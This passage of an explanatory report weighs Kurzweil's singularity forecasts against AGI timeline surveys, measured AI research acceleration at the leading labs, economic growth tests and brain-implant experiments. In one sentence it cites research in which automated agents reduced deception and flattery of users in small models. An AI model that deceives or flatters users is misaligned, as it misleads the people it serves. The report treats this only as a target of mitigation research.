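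| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI better than the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
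| Quiggin | Superhuman AI | "20 years away" | October 2026 |

### How much these forecasts can show

The wording of a question can change the answer by more than the whole range in the table. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should have been the same or earlier. People apparently picture different things by tasks and occupations, and neither date deserves much trust as a precise estimate.

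*Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misreported the answers. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. An expert certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid.

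Some forecasts don't define the event. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by a technology investor, ended its predictions in October 2026 with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that nobody can score this a year later without a definition. It can also be unclear what a headline date means. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and spreads the rest over the following decades, 2027 can be the most likely year even though AGI will probably come after it.

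Combining forecasts can produce odd results too. Metaculus forecasters expect weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months after that. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecasters' date for general AI. Different people answered each question, and medians can't strictly be added, but most of the forecasters probably don't believe superintelligence will arrive before general AI.

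Forecasters also aren't independent. Metaculus users can see the community's median before they enter their own, and many people moved their dates at once after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes several of these changes, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Within days, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence could come as soon as 2027. If ten people change their forecasts because of one report, they are all interpreting the same piece of new evidence. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and complained that people should have moved their dates months earlier.

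Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates because they need investors to pay for data centres, but they can also see models that nobody outside has tested. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading labs. The lab staff may have inside knowledge, or they may be influenced by working for companies that depend on rapid progress. The AI Futures Project also has a reason to favour early dates, since it wants companies to pause or slow development, and an early date makes that more urgent.

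We can check each group's record so far only over short periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He found that what the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades only one of five settled predictions as correct and marks Musk's forecast for 2025 as missed. But it collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be worse than average.

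In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The most sceptical quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 per cent or less. AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. This doesn't refute a 30 per cent forecast, but those experts should probably bring their other dates forward.

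However, being right about next year doesn't necessarily mean being right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AGI by 2030 predicted that year's results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups largely agreed about test scores but disagreed about how far AI would still be from AGI after reaching them, and only time or much better tests can settle that disagreement.

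### His date or his method

When Science Friday asked why he had been right and others wrong, Kurzweil credited his graph of computing prices. If the graph were the reason for expecting AGI by 2029, other people could have reached the same date from it in 2005. But Metaculus forecasts have followed AI's abilities much more than the price of computing. They moved sharply in 2022 and 2023 as language models improved. The median date for general AI then rose to 2033 during 2025 and returned to 2030 in 2026, while chips kept getting cheaper.

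Today's forecasters also use different evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI can replace programmers from trends in how much it speeds up their work, the length of the tasks it can finish, and the leading company's revenue. Its model still includes computing power, but the group doesn't set a date by comparing a computer with a brain. The best-known modern forecast that did was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a more careful version of Kurzweil's approach. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI to match people, using the brain as one guide. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, which is still later than Kurzweil's 2029.

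He still deserves some credit for the method. He argued for decades that much cheaper computing would make human-level AI possible, and today's systems could not exist without it. Many people who dismissed his date in 1999 had no better way of choosing one. But neither the $1,000 brain nor the brain models that his calculation relied on have arrived. If AI matches people by 2029, he will have got the date right partly for other reasons.

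*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This counts against the view that more computing alone will be enough. However, the researchers were not asked to rule out AGI by other routes, and companies have changed their methods since.

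### Forecasts of the merger

None of the forecasts in the table is about people merging with AI or their own minds becoming more capable. Forecasters have said more about when machines will far surpass people. The experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed expected superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and most of the newer forecasts imply that superintelligence will come well before 2045.

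The closest forecasts to the merger come from two Metaculus questions about mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. Forecasters give uploading a 0.5 per cent chance of happening before AGI and a 4.5 per cent chance of happening by five years after AGI. Fewer than 100 people answered each question, and uploading is a different and probably harder task than connecting a living brain to the cloud. If AGI arrives in late 2030, the second forecast will also extend only to 2035, a decade before Kurzweil's date.

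## Whether research and the economy are speeding up

If a singularity is coming, progress should accelerate before it arrives, first in AI research and later in the wider economy. By late 2026, the evidence of acceleration was fairly good at Anthropic and mixed at its rivals. US economic growth was strong but within the range of earlier booms.

### Measurements inside the AI companies

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational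 investment.

Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI, reports that AI completed 91.3 per cent of the company's code changes as of September, but only 11.9 per cent of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1 per cent still needed a person to steer them or contribute. They could include both a change that needed three short corrections and one whose core an engineer rewrote by hand, so the figure is a much better measure of how often people stay involved than of how much of the work they do.

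In an interview published on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that each struck a different balance between speed and depth, so counting releases is a poor way to measure progress.

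His statement and the October finding can both be true. If improvements get harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its pace. AI would then be a major factor in the lab's gains without making them come any faster.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the estimate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95 per cent interval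 of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's contribution.

These estimates depend quite heavily on the method of analysis and the models included. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the gains extended beyond them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

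Outsiders can't check the conclusion either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. He thinks the data from unreleased models rule this out. The disagreement matters because one step up followed by steady progress would not lead to an explosion.

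Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. What a model can do depends on how much computing power went into training it and how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the pace means going from two units to four. If computing power still contributes one, better algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast.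 Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas too. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Making discoveries twice as fast with the same computers then takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra adds to this because researchers who work faster use up the easy discoveries sooner, and arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

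The match is less impressive than it looks, since the tenfold figure depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, and the twelvefold one relies on the staff's own impressions. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. She also argues that the speed-up could lead to further speed-ups, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Her simple model also shows how demanding that extrapolation is. Doubling the pace again, from four units a year to eight, would require algorithms to contribute seven. Unless the labs also had much more computing power for experiments, their effective labour would have to rise more than fivefold, from nine times the original level to 49 times, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. AI might supply that labour because, unlike people, software can be copied.

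The amount of code that companies produce is a worse guide. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before a preview of the company's coding tool came out, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. Both figures come from Anthropic's own account of how AI helps build its models. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the output of code only so far. For example, a researcher might spend half the week coding and half deciding what to try, with every experiment needing both. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole week deciding and run twice as many experiments. An eightfold rise in code means either that researchers can partly replace careful thought with trying more things, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old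 code was.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It reported that its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to rise by less than those measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

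The agents performed unevenly in newer measurements from OpenAI. They completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking on training runs, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in making models run. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on such agents.

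### Whether AI can choose what to research

AI agents have done best at research where a computer can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they worked on in small open models, including deception and flattery of the user. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is real research on an important subject, but somebody had already identified the ten problems and found a way to measure them, which is often the harder part.

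Judging research before it is done is a different skill. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs, all for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and the other two scored near it, according to her write-up, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

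Ninety-two pairs are too few to show that newer models have worse judgement. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about nineteen times out of twenty, so even the original best score was barely distinguishable from guessing. The reruns do suggest that the improvements that let AI settle famous mathematical problems in 2026 have not obviously made it better at telling which research is worth doing.

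Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could match a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes, without having seen the paper on it. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, and the agents might have done better with another. In a separate trial of open-ended research, described by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

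Progress could speed up a lot even if people still chose the problems and AI did most of the rest. But the acceleration would be harder to keep compounding, because the work left to people would limit the pace.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics. He defined the singularity as a point after which economic growth rises sharply as improvements in information technology cascade through the economy. He argued that the key question is how easily information can substitute for other inputs, such as human labour.

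*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation. The amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital (machines, buildings and software) 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, so when capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, businesses use about 1.25 per cent more of it per worker. Spending on capital therefore rises relative to wages even as capital gets cheaper. The rate of innovation never changes, but growth accelerates because the part of the economy that improves fastest keeps getting bigger.

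The acceleration can take a long time. In this kind of model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity. For σ = 1.25, the power is 0.2. If capital starts with 40 per cent of all income, the ratio has to rise from 0.67 to 9, or 13.5-fold, for its share to reach 90 per cent. Effective capital per worker then has to rise by a factor of 13.5⁵, or about 450,000. At 10 per cent growth a year that takes 137 years, though investment in more machines would shorten it. With an elasticity of 2, the power is 0.5 and the same change takes 55 years. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share shrinks and the model produces no singularity.

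Nordhaus derived six things that should happen as a singularity approaches, and compared them with the data:

| Expected near a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising, but about a century away |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital grows relative to output | The ratio was slowly falling |
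| Information technology dominates capital | Its share was rising, but more than a century from dominance |
| Wage growth accelerates | It was slowing |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as failures in his post. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on a forum for effective altruists, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not occur before 2100, which is 55 years after Kurzweil's date of 2045.

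The tests are good evidence that the computers of the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries were not bringing on a singularity, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Nordhaus's data come from a period when computers could replace people only at certain tasks, so a low elasticity was to be expected. If AI learned to do nearly everything a worker does, the elasticity could rise well above any in his data, and extrapolating from past trends would miss the rise.

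His productivity test can be compared with a long historical record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. It found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold. On average, research productivity halved every 13 years, so the US had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

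If that continued until 2045, research effort would have to rise about 2.8-fold to maintain today's growth, and about 5.5-fold to double it. AI that could do research would make those increases fairly easy to achieve. But because the first 2.8-fold rise would only maintain growth, AI could help a great deal without speeding it up.

### The US economy in the third quarter of 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026). At that rate, output would double in 16 or 17 years. The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of business investment driven by AI. But growth in a single quarter can be high for many reasons, including more people working longer hours.

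Productivity is closer to what Nordhaus meant. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, found that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. This is around the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years, so his first test is still not met.

The second has moved slightly in the direction he expected. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of national income in the quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. However, employees' share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and capital is still very far from receiving nearly all income.

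Building data centres has added less to the economy than the spending on them suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that it had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent so far. The United States imports most of the equipment, and GDP counts only domestic production. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. These are increases in the level of GDP, not in its annual growth rate. Furman called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

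### Why a collapsing price may add little to growth

Computing could keep getting cheaper rapidly without adding much to total economic growth. John Quiggin argued in 2005 that the effect on growth depends on how much more computing people buy when its price falls. If they buy enough to raise their total spending on it, computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If their total spending falls instead, its rapid progress matters less each year.

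Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 on computing, and the price of computing halves every two years while nothing else improves. If each halving leads people to buy 41 per cent more computing relative to other things, their spending on it falls to about $3.50 of every $100 after the first halving and 16 cents after the tenth, when computing costs about a thousandth of its original price. Another thousandfold fall in price would benefit them little, because they already spend almost nothing on computing. The table compares this case with ones in which people respond more strongly to lower prices.

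| Extra computing bought, relative to other things, when the price halves | Share of spending after 20 years | Growth from cheaper computing in year 1 | In year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% (elasticity 0.5) | 0.16% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 100% (elasticity 1) | 5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 183% (elasticity 1.5) | 63% | 1.9% | 25% |

The technology improves at the same rate in all three rows. In the first, its contribution to growth almost vanishes, and in the third, growth explodes. The steady growth in the second requires an elasticity of exactly 1, which is why Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge.

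Lighting, for example, became vastly cheaper and now takes up a small part of most household budgets. AI chips currently look more like the third row. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing capacity sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year while its price has fallen by about a third a year, so buyers have been spending about two-thirds more each year. If the falling price were the only reason for the growth in capacity sold, the elasticity would be about 2.3.

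Companies are also buying computing power because AI has become more capable and because they expect profits that may not come. Demand could stay this strong for years if AI keeps taking on new kinds of work. It would weaken once more computing no longer solved the remaining problems.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this position in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

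Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where slow clinical trials limit what faster drug discovery can achieve. They ask whether testing could be sped up, for example by doing more of it on computers, and what regulators would have to change. They don't treat the slow trials as proof that AI will disappoint, but they think the answers to such questions will affect the date of a medical revolution more than the next improvement in AI will.

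Governments could also slow AI research. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November that US law should make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. Progress could still be very fast under such a rule, but the time between generations could not shrink towards zero, which is a requirement of the mathematical models in which AI's abilities become infinite.

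Some people who expect an explosion reply that the statistics should look ordinary beforehand. According to *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint piece by writers from both camps, both sides expect AI to behave mostly like a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of AGI. They also expect it to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029, even after it has reached the top of existing benchmarks. If that is right, we can't tell from a year of ordinary productivity growth which side is correct.

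Signs of an AI-driven speed-up could appear late in national growth figures. If an AI sector produced 0.1 per cent of a country's output and doubled every year at constant prices, it would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. National growth often varies by that much anyway, and those four years would look very much like the US figures for 2026. In the seventh year the sector would add more than six points, which would be obvious.

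They would also look like the early years of a sector that grows quickly for a while and then levels off, which is far more common. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, as the effects of computers belatedly reached the statistics, but it slowed again about ten years later without leading to a singularity.

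The case for a late take-off therefore needs some support from measurements that should change before GDP does. The doubling of progress at Anthropic is the kind of early sign we would expect, but Google DeepMind's index has held steady. A few more years of measurements should show whether the pace at the leading labs keeps rising or has settled at a higher level. The economic figures have longer to change, since Kurzweil's date is still 19 years away. But if the labs kept accelerating into the mid-2030s and productivity still grew at 2 per cent, it would become very hard to believe that the economic effects were only delayed.

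## Experiments on joining brains to computers

Surgeons have put experimental implants into the brains of dozens of paralysed people, who use them to move a cursor, type or speak through a computer. These devices read signals from a small patch of brain. The merger Kurzweil forecasts would also require sending signals into the brain, at a vast number of points, in healthy people and without surgery. Researchers have managed small parts of this in animals, but no one has built the nanobots he describes.

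### How the merger would work

Kurzweil's plan to join brains to computers starts from his theory of the neocortex. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he put its capacity at 300 million pattern recognisers. In his theory, these form a hierarchy, where lower ones detect simple things such as the strokes of a letter and upper ones respond to abstract things such as irony. He points out that our ancestors last gained more neocortex when *Homo sapiens* evolved, and he wants to add to it again.

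The new layers would be simulated neurons running on computers in the cloud. Nanobots in the brain would send them signals from the top of the biological hierarchy. The simulated neurons would find patterns too abstract for the brain alone and send the results back. Kurzweil also expects a large gain in speed, because neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and electronics at several billion. He told Science Friday that thinking would feel the same, except that answers would appear without our typing anything.

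| Step | Kurzweil's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny devices reach the brain through the blood | 2030s | Simple stimulators have done so in mice |
| They read from the upper neocortex and write to it | 2030s | Surgical implants read about 1,000 points and write to far fewer |
| Computers add layers of virtual neurons | 2030s | Nobody has tried |
| Minds expand millions-fold | 2045 | Depends on all the earlier steps |

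Kurzweil has not settled on what the nanobots would be. In 2013 he described them as computerised devices the size of blood cells. Miles's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* covers a Singularity University event where Kurzweil described them as tiny robots made from strands of DNA. By 2024 he was describing "robots the size of molecules", according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. A red blood cell is roughly a thousand times as wide as a large protein molecule, so its volume is about a billion times greater. Engineers can imagine fitting a sensor, a transmitter and a power supply into a device the size of a blood cell, but hardly into one the size of a molecule.

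### Implants that read the brain

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has the largest group of users. Its first was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake. Vance's *The Merge* describes how, in January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. When Arbaugh imagines moving a cursor, software recognises the pattern of brain activity and moves the cursor.

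Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company start a pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, may be eligible. The company has not said how many people it will recruit or how long the trial will last.

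The best results in speech come from BrainGate, an academic programme that has been testing implants since 2004. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, received 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls the muscles used in speaking. When he tries to talk, software turns the signals into words. In a 2025 preprint, the research team reported that he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute. Ordinary conversation is about 160. In formal tests, the system got over 99 per cent of his words right. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk through it for twelve hours at a stretch.

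Doctors can implant Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying electrodes, without opening the skull. They thread it through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. The vessel wall blurs the signal. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports an average bandwidth of 233 hertz, stable over 12 months, but detecting the spikes of single neurons requires frequencies in the thousands of hertz. The first two users typed 14 and 20 characters a minute and needed an eye tracker to move the cursor.

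Precision Neuroscience lays a film of electrodes on the brain's surface. It has FDA clearance to leave the film in place for up to 30 days, so it has mostly tested the film during surgery that patients needed anyway. In one operation in 2024, surgeons used four films with a total of 4,096 electrodes. Paradromics began human trials in 2026 of an implant meant to restore speech. In October, the FDA let it recruit across the United States instead of only within a four-hour drive of its hospitals.

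In China, a team at Tsinghua University placed eight electrodes outside the brain's tough outer membrane. The first user, a man with a spinal injury, could grasp objects with a motorised glove. Another Chinese implant, Beinao-1, has 128 channels and had been implanted in three people by March 2025. Patients used it to control a robotic arm.

| Implant | Electrodes | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
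| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | More than 30 | Cursor control at up to 8 bits a second for the first user |
| BrainGate speech implant | 256 | Harrell | 56 words a minute |
| Synchron's first Stentrode | 16 | 10 | 14 and 20 characters a minute for the first two users |
| Precision Neuroscience | 1,024 per film | Dozens, for short periods | Recording during surgery |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | First participants in 2026 | Speech trial under way |
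| Tsinghua's NEO | 8 | First user in 2023 | Grasping with a motorised glove |
| Beinao-1 | 128 | Three by March 2025 | Control of a robotic arm |

The hardware still fails mechanically. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, about 85 per cent of the threads had pulled out of his brain. Neuralink restored his control by changing the software, and his speed later passed its earlier peak. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that Synchron was preparing for its own pivotal trial in June 2026. In November Synchron stopped recruiting for a trial of its second-generation device because of problems with the lead, the wire that joins the electrodes to the electronics. The company said it had found no safety risk and that the FDA had not asked for the pause.

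Brain implants look more durable than they did a decade ago. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) found that most of the implants in 14 BrainGate participants continued to pick up intended movements, in one case for 7.3 years. Paradromics (2026) reports more than four years of stable recording, though only in two sheep.

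The safety record is harder to judge. BrainGate's first 14 participants had their implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They had six serious device-related problems, or one for every five or six years of use, but no brain infections or deaths from the device. That risk might be acceptable to someone who can't speak, but it would be hard to justify for a healthy person who wants quicker answers. Newer devices may have lower rates if they are fully implanted, because they don't need a plug through the skin as BrainGate's system did. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, warns that comparisons are difficult because the groups are small, sometimes overlap and lack complete long-term follow-up.

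### Sending signals into the brain

All these implants were built mainly to get information out of the brain. To be useful, Kurzweil's virtual neurons would also have to send their results back into the brain, and work on that is less advanced.

Neuralink's next product, Blindsight, is meant to turn images from a camera into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, so that blind people see points of light. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that on 3 December Musk called the first human implant imminent. Others have tried the idea on a smaller scale. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues described a woman, blind for 16 years, who spent six months with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex and could recognise the edges of objects and some letters.

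Experiments on memory are closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps form memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied each patient's successful recall, then stimulated the hippocampus with a pattern based on it. Short-term memory scores improved by about 37 per cent. The stimulation helped patients store something they had just seen, but it didn't give them any knowledge from outside.

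One device can now do both jobs, in a limited way. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company Cortec, stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and let him control a computer. Cortec believes this is the first such case.

In 2008 Kurzweil predicted in Scientific American that neural implants would improve our senses, memory and thinking during the 2020s. Hampson's experiment shows that this was not absurd, but with three years of the decade left, no such implant is available to healthy people.

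Kurzweil himself says that AI reaches its answers by statistical processes very unlike human thought. In *We Are the Borg*, published in The American Scholar, the science writer Sam Kean asks whether connecting a brain to an AI would produce anything but "an incoherent jumble".

Cochlear implants are the best reason to think joining brains to computers might work. They use at most a couple of dozen electrodes to replace thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear, and the result sounds strange at first. Most adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak come to understand speech again within months, because the brain adapts to the new signal. With Harrell's implant, the software adapted too, learning to decode his speech without anyone having a full theory of how the brain produces it. But the brain already has a region of cortex for processing sound. Nobody knows whether it could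 learn to use a layer of abstract thought that no brain has ever had.

### Devices that travel in the blood

Animal experiments give some support to Kurzweil's idea of reaching the brain through its blood vessels. Almost every neuron lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary, which is near enough for an electrode there to detect its spikes. The Stentrode began with experiments in sheep, in which Thomas Oxley and colleagues recorded brain signals from inside a blood vessel for up to 190 days. In 2023 Anqi Zhang and colleagues guided an extremely flexible probe into rat brain vessels less than a tenth of a millimetre wide and recorded single neurons through the vessel wall, though the probe was still attached to a wire.

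In November 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT reported a wireless version that travels to its target through the bloodstream. They made light-powered electronic devices smaller than a cell and attached them to monocytes, a type of immune cell that moves towards inflammation. They inflamed a region deep in the brains of mice, then injected the hybrids into the animals' bloodstream. The cells carried the devices out of the blood and into the inflamed tissue. When the researchers shone near-infrared light through the skull, the devices stimulated neurons to within about 30 micrometres of the target.

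This is the nearest thing yet to Kurzweil's first step, because the devices reached the brain without brain surgery. They do much less than a nanobot would have to, since they turn light into current but can't record, compute or send a message. They also rely on inflammation to guide them, and a healthy person's neocortex is not inflamed. Sarkar's group is aiming at brain diseases, many of which involve inflammation.

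Devices that can record neural signals are still too large to fit in capillaries. In 2025, another team, led from Cornell University, described a wireless implant that transmitted neural signals from mice as pulses of light for more than a year. It is about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, roughly ten times as wide as a capillary, and the researchers had to implant it surgically. The smallest robots that can sense, compute and move by themselves, built by teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan, are about as long as the implant and wider.

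DNA robots are small enough, but they are a different kind of machine. In 2018 researchers folded DNA into tubes that opened on contact with a protein on tumour blood vessels. In mice, the tubes released a clotting agent that cut off the tumours' blood supply. Each tube carries out one chemical instruction and has no electronics to contact the cloud.

The full system is still a proposal. An abstract reposted by Lifeboat Foundation describes a "human brain/cloud interface" that would monitor the brain's 86 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. One type of robot would settle in neurons, one beside synapses and one in the brain's supporting cells. Together they would transmit up to about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. The respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell that Kurzweil used as an example in 2005, also remains a conceptual design.

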